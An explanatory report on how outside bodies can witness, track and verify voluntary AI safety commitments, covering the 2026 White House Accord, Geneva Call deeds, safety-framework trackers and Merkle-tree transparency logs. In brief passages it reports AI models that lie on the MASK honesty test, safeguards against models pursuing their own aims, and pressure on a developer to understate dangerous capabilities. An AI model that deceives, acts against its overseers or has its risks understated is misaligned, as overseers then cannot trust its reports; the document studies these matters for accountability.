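# Attesting AI governance commitments without the state: signatories, auditors and transparency logs

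## What a commitment is and what an outside body can confirm about it

An AI governance commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that binds its own future conduct, whether or not a court could enforce it. The companies that train the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, often promise to test a model before releasing it, to let outside specialists examine it, or to stop work if it passes a danger threshold. Governments sometimes broker these promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists two rounds that President Biden arranged in July and September 2023.

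The developer writes the promise, usually hosts the authoritative copy, and holds nearly all the evidence of whether it has kept it, so anyone relying on the promise needs confirmation from somebody else. Where no law gives that job to a government agency, it falls to archives, research groups, audit firms and the operators of public logs. These bodies can confirm some things far more easily than others.

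On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump then published the Accord on Truth Social, his media company's social network, as a page of text and a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

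The signatories promised four layers of controls and audits, quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. First, a company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and makes sure faults get fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator carries out "independent assessments" of the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

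The promise of an outside auditor takes up a single sentence. Business Standard pointed out that the signatories named no common auditor and set no single testing method. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes letting each company choose its own auditor, with no government licence required, but objects that nobody has settled what sanctions would follow a failure or who decides whether controls are "robust". Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the announcement included no enforcement mechanism.

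Some dates were added on 3 December 2026, when the companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The reported milestones do not include an auditor's name, a method or a penalty for a missed date.

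### Four questions about one promise

Suppose that in 2029 an insurer wants to know what became of the audit promise. It may be unsure whether and when the companies made the promise, whether the text now in circulation is the one they signed, whether their conduct matches it, and whether there are consequences if it does not. Each question requires different evidence, so a body that can settle one may be no help with the others.

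Evidence that somebody made a promise is mostly public: signatures, a dated publication, copies that strangers took at the time, and the signers' own words. The evidence for the Accord is good. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Amodei both told reporters it was "a start", so neither could now plausibly deny having signed. Exactly who owes what is less clear. Individuals signed, and declared in the text that their companies were committed. The White House's list of companies at the December meeting has SpaceX where the September lists have xAI, so a record-keeper has to establish at the time which legal entity is committed. The record should also show who did not sign. A new laboratory that appears next year owes nothing under the Accord, which the Cato Institute regards as its most serious long-term weakness.

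Journalists soon circulated different versions of the accord, although it was a one-page text on public display. In The Tribune's copy of the first layer, the companies monitor "their models"; in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they monitor "its models". Duball's article has the companies promising that models will not access technical systems "in intended ways", where the other copies have "unintended", which reverses the meaning. These look like innocent copying errors, but a reader in 2029 who finds only one copy cannot tell whether it is accurate. Checking it requires a reference copy that somebody fixed at a known time and a way to compare the two. A hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text, would expose all of these errors because changing a single letter produces a completely different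 fingerprint, but only if someone reliable had recorded the hash of the original at the start.

Outsiders cannot make this check if the commitment is secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that in August 2026 the White House went over another voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and had no plans to publish it. The framework covers how the government would vet frontier models before release. Outsiders know that it exists and roughly when the companies saw it, but not what it commits anyone to, and only the few people who hold a copy could tell if it were later edited.

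People's understanding of a promise can also change while its text stays the same. Under the September wording, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. In the White House's December statement, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean something broader or vaguer, and the word "independent" does not appear beside that phrase. Neither statement replaces the other. Someone has to keep both, with their dates, or people will read the later phrase into the earlier document.

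Conduct is much harder to confirm, because the evidence is inside the company: monitoring records, test results, incident reports, and the memories of the engineers who ran the controls. A signed engagement letter is enough to confirm that a company engaged an auditor by 31 December, but judging whether its safeguards are any good requires a standard to measure them against. Under the Accord, the auditor considers whether controls "are operating as intended", and the company that built the controls decides what was intended. A weak control that works exactly as designed would therefore pass. Accountants treat a control's design and its operation separately for this reason, and the Accord's wording covers operation much more clearly than design.

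Evidence that breaking a commitment has consequences would be a penalty clause, a statute or a history of past sanctions, and the Accord contains none of these. According to the Cato Institute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, might be able to enforce the promises indirectly, by punishing companies that break them, because they were made in public. When Trump spoke about people who misuse the models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. The FTC has nonetheless opened an investigation into several AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that it will compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. It is unclear whether the agency will ever base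 a case on the Accord.

### Witnessing, verification, certification, enforcement

An attestation is a signed statement by an identifiable body that a specific claim about a commitment is true. The claim must be specific because a vague one, such as "this company takes safety seriously", can never turn out false. The body must be identifiable so that readers know whose reputation suffers if the claim turns out false.

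The narrowest kind of attestation is witnessing, which confirms that a text or record existed at a certain time. A library witnesses the Accord when it declares "we held a file with exactly this content on 30 September 2026". A body with no expertise in AI can do this because it does not have to understand the file, or vouch for the truth of its contents or for anyone's compliance.

Verification is the work that comes before a statement about conduct, and includes reading the engagement letter, sampling the monitoring records and rerunning tests. An attestation that "the controls worked from January to June" is about as reliable as the verification behind it. It is much weaker evidence if the auditor only interviewed managers than if the auditor tried to break the controls.

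Certification adds a published standard. The certifier declares that a company meets the standard, normally for a stated scope and period, and readers can look up what the certificate covers. Nobody could certify a company against the Accord on the day of signing, because the signatories had no common standard and had agreed only to meet regularly to write one. The White House calls the minimum standards due by the end of January 2027 "internal", and outsiders can look up little in a company's private rulebook.

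Enforcement means penalizing a company that breaks its commitment, which requires power over the company. An auditor who discovers that a developer skipped its tests can tell the board, refuse to sign, or resign, and can also tell the public if the contract allows it. Penalties such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model have to come from someone else, normally a court, a regulator or a customer who can cancel a contract.

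### Why the company's own checkers do not count

Two of the Accord's layers, the internal team and the board committee, are part of the company, so when either declares the controls sound, the company is assessing itself. The company pays the internal team. The signatories called the committee "independent", but in corporate governance an independent director is, roughly, one with no job at the company and no significant business tie to it. Such directors still sit on the company's board and owe it legal duties, and shareholders can replace them.

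Such checkers can still be valuable, since external auditors rely heavily on the records that internal teams keep, and a committee with the power to summon executives may learn more than any outsider. But they don't give outsiders a second party to hold responsible. This matters for the December timetable, under which each company's own board committee is to review the company's compliance with the Accord. The companies "will aim" to have the committees meet for that purpose by 31 January 2027. The outside auditor's reports go to the same committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. Even a hired outsider's independence depends on who pays them, who selects them and who may publish the findings.

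### The kinds of attestor

An attestor is any outside body that attests. Signatories can vouch for one another. Google, for example, can confirm that OpenAI's president signed the same page. Custodians, such as libraries, archives and escrow agents, hold copies and can produce them later. Trackers collect commitments, date them and follow their changes. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the national AI policy framework that the White House (2026) proposed, labelled unofficial and dated as collected on 1 July 2026. Auditors use non-public evidence to examine a company's conduct against a commitment or standard. An embedded evaluator is an auditor whose staff work inside the company for a period, with some internal access. Operators of transparency logs publish append-only lists of records, each list summed up in one short hash. Log witnesses are independent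 servers that confirm with a signature that such a list has only grown. Some computer chips can sign statements about the software they are running, and a reader who relies on those statements is in effect trusting the manufacturer.

Three properties decide how much weight an attestor can bear, and any one of them can occur without the other two.

Stability is how likely an attestor, its signing keys and its records are to remain usable for as long as the commitment matters. If the six signatories endowed a records office for fifty years, it would probably outlast the Accord. But its funders would have an interest in what it held, and its staff could replace a file without anyone outside noticing.

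Neutrality is the degree to which an attestor's findings are independent of the interests of the company, its rivals, funders and governments. A doctoral student with no industry money who saves dated screenshots of safety policies on her own website may be very neutral. But the site will lapse when she changes jobs, and visitors can't check that she never edited an image.

Tamper-evidence means that outsiders can detect later changes to a record, though they may not be able to prevent them. If a developer ran a transparency log of its own policy documents, any reader who had kept an earlier hash could detect a rewritten entry. The developer would still choose what went into the log and could shut it down.

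### Degrees of state backing

State backing means that a government supports an attestor with a legal mandate, public money, compelled access or legal penalties. It comes in degrees, and even an attestor with none of it operates under general law. Without courts, a contract granting an auditor access to a company's records would have little force. The degrees are roughly as follows, with the state examples from Crowell & Moring.

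| What the government supplies | Example | State backing? |
|---|---|---|
| General law open to everyone, such as contract, fraud and consumer protection | An auditor sues a company that breaks the access terms of its contract | No |
| Encouragement and publicity | The White House hosts a signing and agrees dates for hiring auditors | No |
| Public money | A grant pays the staff of a tracker | Yes, in a weak form |
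| Official recognition | California creates a validation process for AI auditors | Yes |
| A mandate on companies | Illinois requires safety audits | Yes |
| Compelled access, with penalties for refusal | A company must by law open its records to an auditor or pay a fine | Yes, in the strongest form |

An attestor "without state backing" therefore relies on general law and, at most, official encouragement. An auditor whom a company hires under the Accord fits that description, even though a president signed it. The FTC's investigation does not change this, because the power to compel testimony belongs to the agency and does not pass to auditors. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describes as including independent third-party evaluation, auditors might move several rows down the table even if their daily work stayed the same.

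General law can also hinder commitments. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

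## Signatories, custodians and trackers: proving that a promise was made and when it changed

An outsider can establish who promised what, and in which words, without entering the company. Signatories, custodians and trackers all do this. One organisation can hold several of these roles, which makes it easy to credit it with confirming more than it has.

| Role | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
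|---|---|---|
| Signatory | That it backed a text on a certain date, and who signed alongside it | That anyone kept the promise, or, unless it kept a copy, that today's text is the one it signed |
| Custodian | The exact words of the signed text, who signed it, and when the copy arrived | That the signers obey it |
| Tracker | That the published text differed between two dates, and what reasons the company gave | What unpublished documents contain, or whether conduct changed along with the words |

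### Armed groups and the Canton of Geneva

Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, grew out of the international campaign against landmines. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, is open to states but not to rebel armies, so in 2000 Geneva Call gave those armies their own document to sign, the Deed of Commitment. Geneva Call has since written four more deeds, on protecting children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. Armed groups had made nearly 120 such pledges by March 2024, according to *As conflict worsens in eastern Congo, 2 armed groups pledge to respect civilians* (Keaten, 2024).

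Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* sets out the procedure, which usually begins long before anyone signs. The armed group must have a chain of command that can carry orders down to every level, and it must give Geneva Call's staff direct access to the territory it controls. If either is missing, the talks continue but there is no deed. The group must also accept the whole text unchanged, so every signatory to the landmine deed has made the same promise, and comparing copies would reveal an altered one. AI companies write their own safety policies, so nobody can detect a change in one company's text by comparing it with another's.

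The signing takes place in Geneva's City Hall, in the room where diplomats adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. The group's political and military leaders sign, and Geneva Call countersigns as witness and "implementation partner". The government of the Republic and Canton of Geneva, a member state of the Swiss federation, signs as custodian and keeps the deed in its archives. Geneva Call (2023) publishes the landmine deed as a blank form. Under its tenth article, the deed takes effect when it has been signed and the canton has received it, so a third party holds a copy from the day it takes effect.

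After the ceremony, the group and Geneva Call follow an implementation plan with a date for each measure, such as issuing an order to commanders or training fighters. Under the third article of the landmine deed, the group agrees in advance to inspections wherever there may be mines. Geneva Call collects the group's own reports, compares them with what journalists, charities and governments know, and makes field visits. Bongard and Somer (2011), in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, counted 41 signatories to the landmine deed by February 2012, of whom 38 had reported on their compliance and 29 had received a field visit. Both worked for Geneva Call, whose system they were assessing, though they say it was short of money and fact-finding expertise.

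If Geneva Call confirms a violation, it first privately urges the group's leaders to put it right. In the most serious cases it can break off the dialogue, report the violations publicly, and repudiate the deed. Geneva Call says it has never taken these steps. That may be because private pressure works, or because an organisation that depends on access is reluctant to lose it.

The case of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), an armed group in the southern Philippines, shows that a custodian's copy of a commitment cannot settle what the commitment covers or whether a signatory has broken it. In 2002 the MILF's leaders admitted using home-made bombs that a fighter set off by pulling a string, and argued that the deed allowed them. Geneva Call's investigators replied that a victim could sometimes trigger such a device, which would make it a banned mine, and the MILF agreed to stop using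 them. Both sides knew the deed's text but disagreed about what it covered. After new allegations in 2008, it took investigators more than a year to reach the sites. They concluded that somebody had used anti-personnel mines in two incidents and probably in a third, but they could not definitively attribute any of them to the MILF.

Nineteen of the 41 signatories were no longer active by 2012. Some had joined governments, and others had dissolved or given up fighting. Because the canton held the deeds, the record did not depend on the signatory groups surviving. AI developers also merge, change names and close, but the Accord's four layers of controls do not include a custodian.

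### Does the canton make the deeds state-backed?

The canton is a government and its archives run on public money, so in a weak sense the custodian is the state. But the canton uses no state powers in this role. It cannot enter a group's territory, punish the group or make it sign, and according to Geneva Call, custody creates no legal obligation for the canton. A university library or a notary could hold the deeds if the tenth article named it instead, though the deeds would lose some ceremony and perhaps some expected permanence.

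Public money matters more to the follow-up. *Preserving Humanity on All Fronts* (2026), Geneva Call's annual report, records income of 18.5 million Swiss francs in 2025. About 95 per cent of it came under a heading that combines public authorities and non-governmental organisations, and the listed donors are mostly governments, including the canton itself. With that money Geneva Call secured fifteen new written commitments in 2025 and carried out nine full compliance reviews. Its income has also been volatile, falling from 12.8 million francs in 2019 to 5.5 million in 2021, and a fall like that threatens the visits and reviews much more than the signed pages in the archive.

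States have also blocked the work. Bongard and Somer report that Geneva Call could not visit five surviving signatories because governments, not the groups, refused access. The Philippine government kept the foreign experts away from the sites in 2002 and let them in only in 2009. Custody itself requires little, which is encouraging for AI commitments. Anyone may deposit a published safety policy in several libraries, in different countries, without the company's consent. If the company also signs the deposited copy, its signature settles whether the text is genuine.

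### The Rome Call: what a signature adds

The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020, has a much more varied set of signatories. Exaudi's *Group Renews Call for AI Ethics* (2021) lists the Academy, Microsoft, IBM and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization among the first. They committed to the principles of transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy (Holy See Press Office, 2024). Leaders of several religions signed in Hiroshima in July 2024, and representatives of the Japanese government, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco attended. The software company Salesforce joined in October 2025.

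A signature's meaning depends on who signs. Microsoft builds AI systems, so its signature commits it, however loosely, to something about its own conduct. A religious leader builds none and has little to comply with. His signature works more like a witness's, because he can confirm that the text existed and which companies signed with him. It also gives those companies a reason not to abandon the principles, since doing so would let down people whose good opinion their customers may value. But they have that reason only if the religious signatories would notice and object in public.

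Another Holy See Press Office (2024) release, on the Hiroshima ceremony, cites a finding that 85 per cent of people identify with a religion and concludes that the Call now represents most people on the planet. This does not follow, because a leader's signature shows only that the leader agreed, and most believers have probably never heard of the document. Even if they all endorsed it, their endorsement would not be evidence about how Microsoft trains its models.

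When Salesforce signed, the Academy's president, Renzo Pegoraro, welcomed it as a way of translating ethics into practice, according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Whether Salesforce does this is hard to check because the Call sets no thresholds or deadlines and, unlike the deed, gives no right of inspection. For example, almost nothing Salesforce could do would plainly break a promise to be inclusive.

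The Call also blurs the line between state and non-state attestors. Pope Francis, who headed a sovereign state as well as a church, founded the RenAIssance Foundation in 2021 to sit alongside the Academy in Vatican City. The Food and Agriculture Organization answers to governments. But neither the Vatican nor the FAO has any legal power over an American software company, and the Vatican's statehood adds about as much enforcement as the canton's. The Vatican is more likely to contribute longevity, since the Holy See has kept archives for centuries.

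Signatories could offer more with little effort. At meetings of armed groups that had signed the landmine deed, some proposed that fellow signatories publicly condemn or expel proven violators, while others wanted to help violators comply. The Academy could start with a narrower but specific attestation, declaring every year that it holds the signed page, that the text is unchanged, and that a named company has not withdrawn.

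### Trackers and the archives they rely on

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the main American AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and adhere to them. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter rules, follows these documents on a website called Watchtower and has kept a separate tracker of the Seoul promises.

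Writing for Watchtower, Gallagher describes the group's recent cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The most solid ones depend only on dates. For example, xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version only in August, six months after the Seoul deadline by Gallagher's count. Anyone with both files and their dates can confirm this.

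Judging whether a company broke a commitment takes more interpretation. xAI's August framework barred the release of a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding tools. Both numbers are public, so the only open question is whether the exception existed when xAI wrote the rule. Trackers can also make mistakes. Gallagher also mentions a later xAI model with an "honesty rate" of 49 per cent, "just below the threshold", which makes sense only if 49 per cent is the rate of lying.

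OpenAI's case resembles the dispute over string-pulled bombs. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity capability. Watchtower said the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. As Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the dispute before release. Geneva Call could at least put its reading to the MILF directly and get an undertaking in return.

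With Google, Watchtower had to rely on inference. On 12 February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the earlier model's safety evaluations still applied, and later said it had run more. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The dates and the spokesperson's answers are on record, but only Google knows which model Deep Think was running on.

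Other trackers collect documents and make fewer judgements. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, keeps a list of companies' safety frameworks and has compared their contents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a list shows which companies have a framework. But where it links to a company's own web page, the company can change the text without any change to the list.

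Web archives fill part of this gap. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, stores dated copies of public web pages in its Wayback Machine. Anyone can ask it to save a page, and it supplies affidavits to people who need to prove in court what a page contained. This is close to pure witnessing, but the record can have gaps because a company might edit a page twice between captures, and the archive sometimes removes copies at a site owner's request. A reliable record therefore requires saving the page on the day of publication and again after every change, and keeping a copy elsewhere. Recording the file's hash at the same time would let strangers check that copy later.

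### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was in Gallagher's view the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. It consisted of if-then rules under which Anthropic would put a specified safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a specified capability. In the original version, the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models whenever its safety procedures fell behind.

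Anthropic's pledge first weakened without any change to its text. California had passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill and, just before the law took effect, published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law did not cover, so a tracker that compared only versions of that policy would have missed the change.

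Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the core pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centers on regular publications that Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

The new condition is weaker and harder to check. Under the old rule, an outsider needed to know what the model could do and whether the safeguards were ready, and Anthropic held the evidence on both. Under the new rule, the outsider also needs to know how large Anthropic's lead is, which depends on rivals' unreleased models, and how large a lead counts as significant. A company that continued without adequate safeguards could now say that its lead was too small, and a tracker would have little evidence to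 contradict it.

Gallagher reports two reasons that people at Anthropic gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

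Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, arguing that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate a promise that cut into returns. Karnofsky largely agrees with them about the pressure but disagrees about how to respond to it. His argument has some force, since a rule that tempts a company to underrate its own models can make its safety reports less honest. But the same argument would justify dropping almost any burdensome promise, and people who had relied on the pledge had no say in the decision to drop it.

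Trackers could easily catch this change because Anthropic gave the new policy a version number and its staff explained it in public. The record can show that the pledge was in force until February 2026 and what reasons the company gave for ending it, but not whether Anthropic would ever have paused.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure compliance from outside the companies. They divided the eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. They gave each of 16 companies one point for every indicator that its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met, and no partial credit. Two of the researchers separately scored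 all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 indicators (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with four indicators (13.3 per cent), though it had signed only in July 2024 and so had five months to publish. The average was 53.3 per cent.

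The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to obtain the model. Eleven companies scored zero, three scored two out of three points, and none scored higher, so the other two must have scored one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, which supports the average of 17 per cent in the paper's summary, not the 22.9 per cent in its results.

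A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public document showing compliance, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, and a company might have good reasons not to describe its defences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that made public promises should account for them publicly. They also point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure must be possible.

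Points can also overstate what a company does. The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92.2 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. A published policy earns the same point whether or not the company follows it.

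The ranking is therefore good evidence of which companies explain themselves but much weaker evidence of which keep their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. The members may be more careful, or they may have more staff to document what they do.

The researchers also found that companies often remove old documents from their websites or bury them several pages deep, so anyone who repeats the exercise in 2029 will depend on archived copies. They released their sources and the reasons for each score, which lets critics challenge individual points. For future commitments, they recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did to meet each promise. Trackers would then have much more to compare, although companies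 would still be writing the reports themselves.

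## Tamper-evidence: how a transparency log and its witnesses work

A dated copy is only as reliable as the organisation that keeps it. A transparency log reduces that dependence, because outsiders can use a short hash of its records to detect a swapped file. Engineers developed Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of such logs, to expose fraudulent website certificates, the files a website uses to prove its identity to a browser. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, which would include a company's safety policy.

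### From a text to a tree of hashes

Suppose a tracker opens a log of AI commitments and enters the White House Accord as its third record. The tracker first calculates the hash of the Accord's file, usually with SHA-256, a public method that gives a 32-byte number whatever the file's length. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has the hash can check whether a file is the same one.

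SHA-256 hashes a file's exact bytes, so a transcript of the Accord has a different hash from the pages Trump posted. The tracker should therefore log the posted files, and log any transcript separately.

Next, the tracker combines the hashes in pairs to build a Merkle tree. With eight records it looks like this:

```
                    root
                /          \
          L1234              L5678
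         /     \            /     \
      L12       L34      L56       L78
     /  \      /  \     /  \      /  \
    L1  L2    L3  L4   L5  L6    L7  L8
```

L3 is the hash of the Accord. L34 is the hash of L3 and L4 joined end to end, L1234 is the hash of L12 and L34 joined, and so on up to a single hash, the root. If someone changes one letter of the Accord, L3 changes, and so do L34, L1234 and the root.

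Laurie and colleagues put a byte of value 0 in front of every record before hashing it, and a byte of value 1 in front of every joined pair. Without these prefixes, a cheat could present the 64 bytes formed by L3 and L4 as a document and produce a valid proof that the log contained it. When the number of records is not a power of two, their rules give the left branch the largest power of two smaller than the total, so a log with seven records has four on the left and three on the right.

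The tracker also has to decide what a record contains. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, which builds a small log for a service that hands out people's encryption keys, calls this the most important decision in deploying a log. A record needs enough information for the people concerned to find it. For a commitment, that might be the company's name, the document's title, its version number, the date it takes effect and the hash of the file.

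Storing a file's hash instead of the file keeps unlawful or malicious submissions out of the log, where nobody could delete them without changing the root. But the text must then survive somewhere else, for instance in the libraries that hold deposited copies. Valsorda insists on saving the original before logging its hash, because outsiders cannot distinguish an operator who has lost a file from one who is hiding it.

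Because the log stores only the hash, a company can also log a secret document. When the White House went over its unpublished evaluation framework with AI companies in August 2026, any of them could have logged its hash that day without revealing the text. If the text ever became public, outsiders could check whether it was the August version. If a document is short or predictable, an outsider could find its text by hashing every likely wording until one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this, provided the company keeps the number and reveals it with the text.

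### Proving that a record is in the log

In 2029 the insurer from the first section receives a file that somebody presents as the Accord. It already has the log's root and wants to know whether this file is record 3. It doesn't need the other seven records. The tracker sends it the record's position and three hashes, L4, L12 and L5678, which together form an inclusion proof. The insurer then does the following:

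1. It hashes its own file to get L3.
2. It joins L3 and L4 and hashes them to get L34.
3. It joins L12 and L34 and hashes them to get L1234.
4. It joins L1234 and L5678 and hashes them to get the root.

If the result matches the root the insurer already had, the file is identical to the one the tracker logged. If the file differs by even one letter, the insurer gets a different L3 and therefore the wrong root. To hide the difference, the tracker would have to find substitute hashes that still led to the right root, and nobody knows how to do that.

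The proof grows slowly because each additional hash doubles the number of records it can cover. A log with a million records needs about twenty hashes, since doubling one twenty times gives 1,048,576. Twenty hashes take up 640 bytes, roughly as much data as a short paragraph of text. To rebuild the tree from scratch, the insurer would have to obtain and hash a million records.

### Checkpoints and growth

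The insurer also needs to know that the root came from the log, so the operator signs a checkpoint, a short statement with the log's name, the number of records and the root hash. In Valsorda's system, the server packs the checkpoint, the record's position and the inclusion proof into one small file. The user's software has the log's public key built in, so it can check the file offline, much as it would an ordinary digital signature.

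New records change the root, so the insurer needs a consistency proof to check that records were only added and the old ones weren't altered. Say the log held six records on Monday and eight on Friday. Monday's root was the hash of L1234 and L56. The tracker sends L1234, L56 and L78. The insurer hashes the first two together, which should give Monday's root. It then hashes L56 with L78 to get L5678, and hashes L1234 with L5678, which should give Friday's root.

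Since L1234 and L56 went into both results, the first six records are the same on both days. If the tracker had edited the Accord on Wednesday, L1234 would have changed and no proof could connect the two roots. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels, or 21 for a million records.

*tlog checkpoint*, a specification for cryptographic software from the volunteer project C2SP, forbids a log's operator from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. If an operator breaks this rule, the two signed checkpoints are themselves evidence, and anyone who holds both can show them to others.

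### The split view

Getting hold of both conflicting checkpoints is difficult. For example, a developer that runs the log of its own policies could secretly maintain two trees. Record 3 could be a safety policy that includes a pledge to pause training in one tree and omits it in the other. The developer shows the first tree to journalists and the second to an investor who dislikes the pledge. Each side receives a properly signed checkpoint, valid inclusion proofs and, as the trees grow, valid consistency proofs, so neither can detect this split view alone.

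Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can get around their checks in this way. They conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy to other specifications. An intruder who steals a log's signing key can also produce a false tree for one chosen victim without the operator noticing.

Readers could protect themselves by comparing the checkpoints they have received, which engineers call gossip. Anyone can do this, but it works only after the fact and only for readers who can reach one another. An attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can block the comparison indefinitely. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed that independent witnesses see and sign every statement before any reader accepts it. An attacker must then either steal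 the keys of enough witnesses as well as the log's key, or submit the false statement to honest witnesses, who may publish it.

Their system, CoSi, combines the witnesses' signatures into a single signature, typically under 100 bytes, and records which witnesses were missing. In tests with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. A log of AI commitments would need far fewer witnesses, and with only a handful the operator can attach each signature separately.

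### What a witness does

C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* uses separate signatures. When a log has a new checkpoint, its operator sends each witness the checkpoint, the size of the last one that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between them. The witness then works through a fixed series of checks:

1. It checks the log's signature, and refuses if it does not recognise the log or the key.
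2. It compares the stated old size with the size in its own records, and refuses if they differ.
3. It checks the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, it checks that the root is also unchanged.
4. It saves the new checkpoint, and only then returns a cosignature with the time.

The witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log, a few lines of text, so the service is cheap enough for organisations to offer free. It may also keep correctly signed checkpoints that fail the third check, since these could prove that the operator cheated.

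The protocol requires the witness to compare sizes and save the result in one indivisible step. Otherwise, even an honest witness could cosign two conflicting versions of a log. Suppose two requests arrive together, one for a log of 100 records and one for the same log at 120. The witness approves both, saves 120, and then overwrites it with 100. Its saved size no longer covers the last twenty records it cosigned, so the operator could replace them with others and get a second cosignature.

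*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a companion specification, defines a witness's signature as a declaration that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen. The witness does not vouch for anything in the records. It may make further promises, for instance that it has copied the whole log, but it must announce them separately. The specification recommends a newer type of signature that should withstand quantum computers, which matters because people may want to check the declaration decades later. These signatures take up 2,420 bytes instead of 64, so five would add about 12 kilobytes to a proof.

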